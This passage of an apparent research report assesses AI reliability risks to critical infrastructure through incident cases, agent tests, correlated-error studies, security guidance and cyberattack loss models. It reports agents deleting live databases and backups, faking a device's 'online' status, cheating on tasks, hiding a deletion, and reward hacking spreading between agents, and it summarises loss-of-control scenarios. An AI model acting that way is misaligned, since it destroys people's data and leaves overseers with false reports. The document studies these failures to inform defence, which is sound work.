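Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called it unacceptable, so the case does not rest on the agent's own account. Replit then automatically separated live databases from development databases, improved its recovery system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases would probably have prevented the deletion, however badly the agent behaved.

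In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did similar damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent used one command to delete the company's live database, and the cloud provider, Railway, allowed the same command to erase the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

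Companies keep backups so that one mistake can't destroy everything, but these backups failed because the agent could reach them. A hospital that lets an agent maintain its patient records would need copies that the agent can't delete and a way to treat patients during those 30 hours.

### Two cases in which AI's role is doubtful

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were linked, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, though many people had wondered whether AI was involved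 in the incidents.

AI may still have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to patch software flaws that AI has found, and a hurried patch can break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. If that is right, people caused the outage while fixing real flaws that AI had found, so it was not a failure of an AI system.

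In the other, far deadlier case, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. This was not a failure of a critical service. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which had helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

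Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

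Outdated intelligence can mislead people with or without AI. AI's main contribution may have been speed, since 1,000 targets in 24 hours is more than 40 an hour, which leaves little time to check each one. A person could approve every strike and still exercise little judgement. Whether that happened remains unconfirmed until the Pentagon publishes what the software recommended and what the officers saw.

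### Where the cases fall on the severity scale

The table uses the Australian scale, on which "limited" is the lowest level. Most placements are rough judgements based on known effects rather than published losses.

| Case | Time until service returned | Severity | Evidence that AI was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco | Next day in most areas | Limited | Strong for the stops, weaker for the wider congestion |
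| Baidu, Wuhan | About four months, then only in part | Probably limited | Unclear, as Baidu has not published the cause |
| AWS cost tool | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Limited | Fairly strong, though Amazon blames its users |
| Amazon shopping site | Six hours for the longest incident | Limited or moderate | Amazon accepts that an AI tool gave bad advice in one incident |
| Replit database | Not reported | Limited | Strong |
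| PocketOS database | 30 hours | Limited | Strong |
| Outages of 11–17 November 2026 | Varied | Unknown, possibly significant | None, apart from the indirect link through patching |
| Minab school strike | Not applicable | At least significant | Disputed |

None of the cases with strong evidence of an AI cause was more severe than "limited". The two that may have been much worse are the two in which AI's role is most doubtful. This pattern is partly due to luck in where the failures happened. A 30-hour failure at a car-rental company inconvenienced customers, but one that long at an ambulance service could have done far more harm.

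The San Francisco case is the closest to a failure that kills people, but it was far from severe. If, hypothetically, a 40-minute delay killed one in 20 of the patients whose ambulances were held up, causing over 200 deaths would take more than 4,000 such delays, slightly more than the number of 911 calls the city received that day. Even a much larger fleet would be unlikely to cause a severe incident this way during an ordinary blackout.

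An earthquake would be more dangerous. The SFMTA points out that broken gas pipes can start fires and that people may have to evacuate along the few roads that survive. Stopped robotaxis could then let a fire spread or trap people in its path, harming more people than a blocked ambulance would. The agency wants the state to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets and to test those plans with the city.

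### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect AI incidents, but their totals can be misleading as a measure of risk. The AI Incident Database, for example, gathers press reports and gives each event a number. Its *Entity* page on Baidu lists the stoppage of 100 or more cars in Wuhan as one incident with three reports, and its *Replit* page lists the loss of Lemkin's database as one incident with five reports. Counting incidents therefore gives both events the same weight, and counting reports would make the database loss look bigger, although it was the smaller event.

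The totals also depend on how much work the editors can do. In the same database, the April 2025 incident that Good Ancestors cites is number 1015, Replit's deletion in July 2025 is number 1152, and the Wuhan stoppage in March 2026 is number 1460. The editors therefore added roughly 40 numbers a month in both periods, although companies gave AI agents far more work in the second. The comparison is crude because editors sometimes add old events late, but it suggests that the count does not track how often AI fails.

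Other records contain plain mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. The monitor's entries, including OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), carry a notice that they should not be treated as the organisation's official views. Someone adding up the harm across thousands of such summaries could not easily find the errors.

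Even an accurate count of failures needs a denominator, such as the number of journeys, tasks or patients, to give a failure rate. A suitable one can be hard to find. For example, dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark traffic lights doesn't give a meaningful failure rate (it would be 23%), because many of the stops happened elsewhere and for other reasons.

Databases also have to decide which incidents to group together. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes a draft scheme from the US standards agency NIST that separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI, including failures in critical infrastructure. A gang that used AI agents to shut down a water company and a triage model that misread heart attacks would both fall into the second category. If the total in that category rose, a government would need to find out whether the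 cause was more crime or worse software.

The most important gap in the record is probably in hospitals, emergency dispatch and benefits offices, where well-documented AI failures from these two years are much harder to find than cases of stopped taxis. AI may work well there, or managers may still use it cautiously, but failures there are also harder to notice than a taxi stopped in the street, which anyone can film. A wrong triage score looks like an ordinary decision, and if a patient who was already ill dies after a low score, the family may never learn that software produced it. Hospitals would find such errors only by regularly comparing the AI's scores with what later happened to the patients.

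## Tests of AI reliability and the arithmetic of shared failure

In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer, so they can count errors that a hospital might never notice. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI agents prevented shutdowns at simulated plants. The agents also ignored warnings, cut power to essential equipment and reported a dead device as working. Most of these tests used small or medium-sized models, so they probably understate what the best models can do. The risk of a severe national incident, though, depends less on the failure rate of any one system than on the chance that many systems fail together.

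### Simulated plants and power cuts

*OperAItor* (2026) tested language models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Ordinary controllers ran the plant, and separate protective systems could shut it down, but the AI agent could change how it ran. The researchers introduced one or more faults in each of 20 scenarios. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With agents based on three small models and a check on each proposed action, it stopped in five to eight. Four scenarios involved a loss of cooling that no single action could have fixed, so five stops is probably close to the best possible result.

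A fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, benefited most from the checks, which cut its stops from 13 to seven. No checking method was best for every model, and having an AI review the proposed actions sometimes made the outcome worse. The test did not measure how far the plant would drift while the agent was deciding.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, simulated power cuts in a home with many connected devices. The agents ran the household, not a utility's grid as the title might suggest. They had to charge an electric car before the power failed, keep critical devices running from its battery, and return everything to normal afterwards. The researchers did 810 runs in total across nine models, none of them a flagship.

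After the power returned, the best model fixed 96% of the faults and the worst fixed 20%. One agent, warned four hours ahead of a power cut, reported that nothing was wrong. Another turned off the fridge, which the system listed as critical. A third could not reconnect a television plug, so it changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and then cited that status as proof that the plug worked. This is harmless for a television, but in a water company's control room the same behaviour would make a broken pump appear to be working.

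The researchers also used software to rewrite the agents' instructions automatically. The new instructions left more charge in the car but less power for critical devices. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best models, met 84% of critical demand with the original instructions but only 62% with the new ones. An operator who looked only at the car's battery would have thought this was an improvement. Qwen3.8-27B is also small enough to run on a home computer without an internet connection, which is useful in a power cut. A utility that wants its AI to keep working during a network outage may also have to use a weaker model that it can run itself.

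Two sets of tests cover the analysis that power engineers do. In *PowerBench* (2026), leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to compare several. Many of the failures came after the agent had found the evidence it needed, so better manuals or wider access to data would not have prevented them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 families of tasks, found that the cheaper and open models that engineers tend to try first still make substantial errors. It also found that when every agent fails a task, the task is often defective, so any low score warrants caution.

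Control engineers normally want a mathematical guarantee, for example that pressure will return to its target after a disturbance. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) finds no such guarantees for language models that control equipment directly, and describes their competence as real but uneven. It favors designs in which a certified controller keeps running the equipment and the model may only adjust the controller's settings within fixed limits. A wrong answer from the model can then make the plant less efficient but shouldn't make it unstable.

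### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right:

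hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

On the updated test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the Zero Energy range in every run.

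A model with a 50% rate can be wrong in far fewer than half of its answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 scores 48 on it, which together with its 50% rate implies that it gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and declines nearly all the rest. Carbon gets 58% right and about 5% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore gets more questions right, but when it gives an answer, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with one in 14 for Carbon. A dispatcher who can ask a doctor instead would probably prefer Carbon, because a wrong answer could kill someone, while a refusal causes only a minute's delay.

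The test doesn't measure how well a model reads a plant's manual, notices a broken sensor or chooses an action. It also doesn't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones. A utility would normally give its AI the relevant documents, which should reduce guessing, though the failures in PowerBench suggest that documents don't prevent every kind of error.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the average rate for each of 20 models over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was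 still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly, which matters for utilities that want to run a model on their own computers.

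GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on one test but guesses more than half the time on the other. A buyer who looked at only one of these results could easily choose the wrong model for the job.

Cawley (2026) gives the case for caring about cheating over a storage folder in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA also reports some evidence for this view from Anthropic research, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the tracker does not test agents on industrial equipment, and its rates depend on which 25 scenarios the company chose. It also does not count honest mistakes, such as an agent misreading a pressure gauge and flooding a street. Testers can also miss cheating, so UK AISI, which uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, treats the resulting rates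 as lower bounds.

### A thousand actions without an error

Small error rates add up when an agent runs part of a service, just as they do over the steps of an attack. If each action succeeds with probability 0.999, the chance that 1,000 actions all succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 actions.

This calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that every action is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. If the agent or its operators catch nine errors in ten before they do harm, the chance of a clean run rises from 37% to about 90%. The chance is also about 90% if errors come in bursts of ten, say because the agent has misunderstood the whole task. But each bad run then contains ten errors, possibly all pushing the plant in the same direction.

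No test described above is large enough to show that an agent reaches a success rate of 0.999. Even an agent that never failed would need about 3,000 trials before a tester could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran each model 45 times with each set of instructions. Operators can run thousands of trials in a simulator, but only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought to simulate.

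### Twenty hospitals and one model

Suppose that 20 hospitals use AI for triage and that each loses its system on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, five or more hospitals will lose their systems on the same day about once in 2,000 years. So when a hospital loses its system, it can almost always send patients to its neighbours or borrow their staff.

Now suppose that a tenth of each hospital's failures come from an AI model that all 20 share. Each hospital still loses its system on 1% of days, so its own records look much the same as before, but all 20 fail together on one day in 1,000.

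Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that affect every similar component at once. If a component fails with probability *p*, the chance of a shared failure is β × *p*, here 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

| Share of failures from a common cause (β) | Event | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five or more hospitals out together | Once in 2,000 years |
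| 1% | All 20 out together | Once in 27 years |
| 10% | All 20 out together | Once in 2.7 years |
| 50% | All 20 out together | Once in about 7 months |

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the true value could be much higher or lower. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, since even with a β of 1%, losing all 20 systems is far more frequent than losing five would be if failures were independent. The model is crude in other ways too, since a shared fault might hit only the hospitals that have installed the latest update, and an outage might last ten minutes instead of a day.

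Hospitals can partly control β. If they install updates on different dates, a faulty version will reach a few of them first. A backup system helps less than it seems to if it runs on the same model as the first. Two systems that each fail on 1% of days would both fail on one day in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on about one day in 925 if β were 10%.

An outage of all 20 systems would still probably fall well short of a severe national incident. A shared fault that gives wrong answers is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed for longer. If the 20 hospitals triage 5,000 patients a day between them and the fault kills one patient in 1,000, there would be five extra deaths a day and more than 200 after about six weeks. Each hospital would average one extra death every four days, which it would probably not notice.

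### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The evidence suggests that using several AI models gives hospitals some protection, but much less than it would if the models made unrelated mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that always move together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors usually ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. The result was much the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

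These correlations greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Averaging three forecasts with independent errors of equal size cuts the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by 67%. The reduction is only 15% at the models' average correlation of 0.77, and would be 53% for people with a correlation of 0.2.

Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found shared errors on multiple-choice questions too, using a measure that such surprises don't affect. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

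Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and also between more accurate models. So as hospitals replace weak models with better ones, each hospital will probably see fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more alike across hospitals. Neither study tested triage, but a hospital group could do so fairly cheaply by giving several models the same past cases and counting how often they make the same dangerous mistake.

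### When agents work in groups

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared fault affects every component at once, but AI agents that work together can also pass faults to one another. Australia's government commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study this risk, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) introduces the results. The main point, according to the institute's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, is that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group.

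The institute identified six failure modes, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists five of them in its announcement. To illustrate these, suppose a water company uses one agent to forecast demand, a second to schedule the pumps and a third to check the schedule.

- **Inconsistent performance:** the forecasting agent is usually right but fails on public holidays, which spoils everything the others do.
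- **Communication breakdowns:** the forecast is in litres, and the scheduling agent reads it as cubic metres.
- **Shared blind spots:** all three agents run on the same model, so the checker overlooks the same mistake as the scheduler.
- **Groupthink:** the checker has doubts but goes along with the other two.
- **Coordination failures:** two agents each assume that the other has arranged a backup pump.

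Testing each agent alone would miss most of these problems. The evidence on correlated errors supports the concern about shared blind spots, and a large set of experiments supports the concern about groupthink. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work, and some of that work contained a cheat that would pass an automatic check.

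Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

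OpenAI's agents behaved similarly during the attack on Hugging Face, when one that had stopped resumed after another urged it on. The result about rejected cheats is the most worrying for a utility. A supervisor who catches an agent faking a pump's status and blocks the action may not have solved the problem if other agents can read the log. It is safer to hide the record from them and restart any that have seen it.

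### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, published advice for operators who want to use AI in systems that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells them to understand AI's particular risks, ask whether they need AI at all, test and govern it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

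The guidance's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that it can invent plausible but false information. The guidance predates the strongest current models, but the guessing rates of late 2026 suggest that AI still invents information. The guidance describes simpler predictive models, which might spot a failing generator from its vibrations, as the usual choice close to the equipment. Language models typically work on the business network with data exported from the plant.

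The main safeguards work in different ways:

- The plant sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no permanent connection back in.
- A person approves important actions. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without such a person, because problems can grow before operators notice them.
- The operator sets a minimum standard for the AI's output. If the output falls below it, the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
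- The operator tests the AI away from the live plant first, then on more realistic equipment.
- Contracts let the operator switch AI features off, and operators ask suppliers whether a product can run without the supplier's cloud.

The first safeguard is probably the most dependable because it doesn't require anyone to notice an error. Running without the supplier's cloud would protect a plant from an outage at the supplier, but 20 local copies of a model would still make the same mistakes.

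Returning to ordinary control works well only if something other than the AI can quickly show that the AI is wrong. A water plant has pressure sensors for this, but triage software has no equivalent. The guidance covers only operational technology, not triage systems, which may need a fallback just as much.

### People as the backup

Most of these plans ultimately depend on a person to check the AI or take over from it. The agencies recognise that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. The guidance recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. It cites no experiments on how fast skills fade and sets no minimum amount of practice.

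Checking an AI's answers is hard because most of them are right. Suppose a dispatch centre takes 1,000 calls a day and its AI makes a dangerous mistake on five of them. If a nurse catches four of the five but also wrongly overrules 2% of the correct answers, the nurse makes about 20 unnecessary changes a day, and only one in six interventions is justified. Managers who see those figures might well tell nurses to overrule the AI less often. If the nurses then catch only two of the five mistakes, three dangerous errors a day will get through instead of one.

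The nurse and the AI may also fail on the same calls. If a caller describes a heart attack as indigestion, both start from the same misleading description. Multiplying their error rates would then underestimate how often both fail. Two products built on one model are poor backups for each other for the same reason.

Manual fallback has a different weakness, because staff get less practice at it when the AI is more reliable. If the AI is down on 1% of days, a nurse who works 200 shifts a year works without it about twice a year. If it is down on 0.1% of days, that happens about once in five years. Suppose that practised staff fail to cope on 5% of the days when the AI is down, and unpractised staff on 50%. The service would then break down on 0.05% of days in both cases, so making the AI ten times more reliable would not make the service more reliable. The 50% is a guess, but a hospital that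 never practises can't know its own figure.

Hospitals and utilities can measure both kinds of failure. To test how well staff check the AI, they can mix known wrong answers into simulated calls and count how many the staff catch. About 100 such answers would give the catch rate to within ten percentage points. To test how well staff work without the AI, they can switch it off for a shift, at first with extra staff present, and see how much work gets done. Hospitals that share a model should sometimes do this on the same day. A hospital that practises alone may cope by sending patients to nearby hospitals, and would not find out that those hospitals plan to do the same.

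## What large outages have cost and what loss models predict

Two digital failures in 2024, a ransomware attack on an American health payments company and a faulty software update, cost enough to count as severe national incidents. Neither involved an AI agent. Attacks that tampered with industrial equipment have done much less harm so far. They caused blackouts in Ukraine that lasted hours, and there are no reports that the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites cut power to any homes. Models that predict far larger losses generally assume that attackers can keep a service down for days or weeks.

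### Attacks on industrial equipment

On 23 December 2015 attackers hit three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016), by the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre and a security training company, found that the attackers caused the blackout by operating the distributors' own control systems. Their malware only helped them get in and slowed the repairs. According to *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* (Kessler, 2016), most customers had power again in less than six hours. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, though the three distributors were still working under restrictions two months later.

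A year later, attackers used malware to switch off a substation near Kyiv automatically at a preset time, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity consumption for just over an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, believes the blackout was only the first step. The attackers also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have led to physical damage, but that part of the attack failed.

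The cyberattack that came closest to endangering lives hit a Saudi refinery in 2017. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that a Russian government researcher and others put malware called Triton on the refinery's safety system. They designed it to let the plant run dangerously while appearing normal. Triton caused a fault instead, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. E&E News identifies the site as Petro Rabigh and reports that engineers in the control room had noticed nothing unusual before the shutdown on 4 August. The prosecutors' account comes from an indictment, so no court has tested it.

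The Polish attack took place on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes an attempt to destroy equipment and data at 30 or more wind and solar farms and at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. The attackers had enough access to stop generation, but the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had gone offline. At the heat plant, security software blocked the malware. Intruders had been active in the plant's network since March, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people throughout.

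CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that the attackers had done more damage at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system there, but staff reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. Investigators needed more than three months to find out how the attackers had reached the equipment, and the public did not hear of this attack for seven months. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, whereas the security firms ESET and Dragos suspect a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

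### Outages caused by a loss of IT

Colonial Pipeline supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, its chief executive, Joseph Blount, said at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). After finding ransomware on its office computers in May 2021, the company halted the pipeline within about an hour and kept it closed for five days, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack*. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and many filling stations ran out.

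A supervisor stopped the Colonial pipeline in case the malware spread to its controls, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports. The attackers had not touched those controls. Many of the workers who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had been retiring. Staff got some sections running manually, but executives decided it would be faster to pay the US$4.4 million ransom. The US government later recovered most of the money.

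Nobody has published a reliable total for the economic damage. The pipeline carries more than 100 million gallons a day, so about 500 million gallons arrived late. That fuel was worth US$1.5 billion at US$3 a gallon, but most of it was delayed rather than lost, so the true cost was probably much lower.

The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did lasting damage, mostly to hospitals whose own systems the attackers never breached. Change handles 15 billion transactions a year, including insurance checks, prescriptions and payments, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. In a March 2024 survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. About 60% needed between two weeks and three months to return to normal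 after Change's systems were working again.

The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) also found that 82% of the hospitals surveyed had cash-flow problems, and more than a third of those said the attack affected over half their revenue. Insurers had delayed an estimated US$6.3 billion in payments by 9 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack*.

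Change's owner, UnitedHealth, put its own 2024 costs from the attack at US$3.09 billion (about A$4.7 billion), more than twice the A$2 billion threshold for a severe national incident. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* adds that the company lent US$9.03 billion to hospitals and other providers. Adding the loans and delayed payments to UnitedHealth's costs would overstate the loss, because providers had to repay the loans and eventually received much of the delayed money. TechTarget reports that the attackers also exposed the data of 192.7 million people. Nobody has established whether any patients died because of the attack.

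Investigators linked a death to the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which analyses blood for hospitals in south-east London. The attack disabled Synnovis's computers, and hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures. Hospitals could no longer match patients' blood quickly, so they used more O-type blood, which is safe for most people, and the National Health Service appealed for donors across England. In 2025 King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Synnovis estimated its costs at about £33 million (A$63 million).

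In 2023 a team of health economists compared Medicare patients who were in US hospitals during ransomware attacks with similar patients at other times. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 of these patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the total death toll was probably higher, but the deaths were spread over many attacks and five years.

The most expensive outage of 2024 was an accident that began on 19 July, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but affected organisations had to repair many of the machines one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost US$5.4 billion, or roughly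 A$8 billion.

### Where the greatest harm came from

| Incident | What failed | Length of the interruption | Deaths established | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Equipment | Under six hours for most customers | None | None |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Equipment | Just over an hour | None | None |
| Triton, 2017 | Equipment | Two emergency shutdowns | None | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | IT | Five days | None | US$4.4m ransom |
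| Change Healthcare, 2024 | IT | Weeks to months | None | US$3.09bn to its owner |
| Synnovis, 2024 | IT | Months | One | About £33m |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | IT | Hours to days | None | US$5.4bn to large US companies |
| Poland, 2025 | Equipment | Short, with no loss of heat | None | None |

In four of these eight cases the harm came from manipulated equipment, and in the other four from IT systems disabled by attackers, a faulty update or the owner's own precautions. The difference in scale is more informative than the even split, because these are famous cases and not a random sample. Both severe incidents were IT failures, as was NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and caused more than US$10 billion in damage, according to the White House.

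IT failures cost more because one company can serve a whole country. The attack on Change Healthcare interrupted payments to hospitals across the United States, a wider effect than stopping a single turbine.

US incidents also pass a dollar threshold more easily because the country is so large. Scaled down to Australia's population, the Change Healthcare attack would have cost about A$370 million and the CrowdStrike outage about A$640 million. Both would rank as "significant", one step below "severe". But a small country may have only one or two companies that can do such work, so a single failure could affect a larger share of its hospitals.

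### Putting a price on a blackout

Analysts often estimate the cost of a blackout by multiplying the electricity that customers did not receive by an assumed value for each megawatt-hour (MWh):

cost = power lost × hours × value of a lost MWh

If Australia lost 5 gigawatts of supply, roughly the average demand of the state of Victoria, for 24 hours, customers would go without 120,000 MWh. At an assumed A$15,000 per MWh, this would cost A$1.8 billion, just under the threshold for "severe". The blackout would cross that threshold after about 27 hours, or after just over 13 hours at A$30,000 per MWh, so the result depends as much on the assumed cost per MWh as on the length of the outage.

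By the same method, the 2015 attack in Ukraine was far from severe. If each of the 225,000 customers used an average of one kilowatt and lost power for six hours, the outage would cost about A$20 million at Australian values. The attackers would have needed to cut off 100 times as much electricity for the cost to reach A$2 billion.

The formula counts every hour without power equally, although the tenth can be much worse than the first. Freezers warm up, phone masts drain their batteries and hospitals start to run low on generator fuel. The formula also leaves out deaths. In February 2021 a winter storm left about 4.5 million Texas homes without power, some of them for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. The power cuts did not cause all of these deaths, but the storm shows how a blackout could kill enough people to count as "severe",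 though it would probably have to last for days in extreme weather.

### Lloyd's "Business Blackout"

*Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the London insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known model of a cyberattack on a power grid. In its scenario, malware damages 50 large generators in the north-eastern United States, removing 18,000 megawatts of capacity. The wider grid then fails, leaving 93 million people without power.

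The main inputs are the number of damaged generators and the time needed to restore supply. In the middle version, half the power is back after three days and 90% after three weeks. Businesses and households lose about US$130 billion directly, and indirect effects on the economy over five years bring the total to US$544 billion. Across the three versions, the total ranges from US$243 billion to more than US$1 trillion.

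The restoration time is the weakest assumption. The damaged generators make up only about a tenth of the region's capacity. Most of the others would have shut down to prevent damage, and undamaged plants can usually restart within about a day. Spain and Portugal restored nearly all their supply within a day of the 2025 blackout, though they had no damaged generators to replace. Attackers would probably have to destroy several hundred generators, rather than 50, to keep half the supply off for weeks through damage alone.

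Lloyd's answers that power companies would hesitate to reconnect their plants until they knew what had destroyed the generators. Colonial Pipeline's managers were similarly cautious when they shut down equipment that the attackers had not reached. A second attack as the power came back would make power companies even more cautious. The missing tenth would also be harder to replace during a heatwave, when a region has little spare capacity. But governments would press the companies to take some risks rather than leave millions of people without power for three weeks. The scenario is possible, but it is more useful for estimating how a very long blackout would affect the economy than for judging how likely one is.

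### Models of lost control over AI

Lloyd's costed one attack in detail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead reviewed 130 works to find out how much harm people have in mind when they write about losing control of AI. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. Two of the 12 involve disruption of critical infrastructure, and four end in human extinction. The others cover pandemics, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and manipulation of people.

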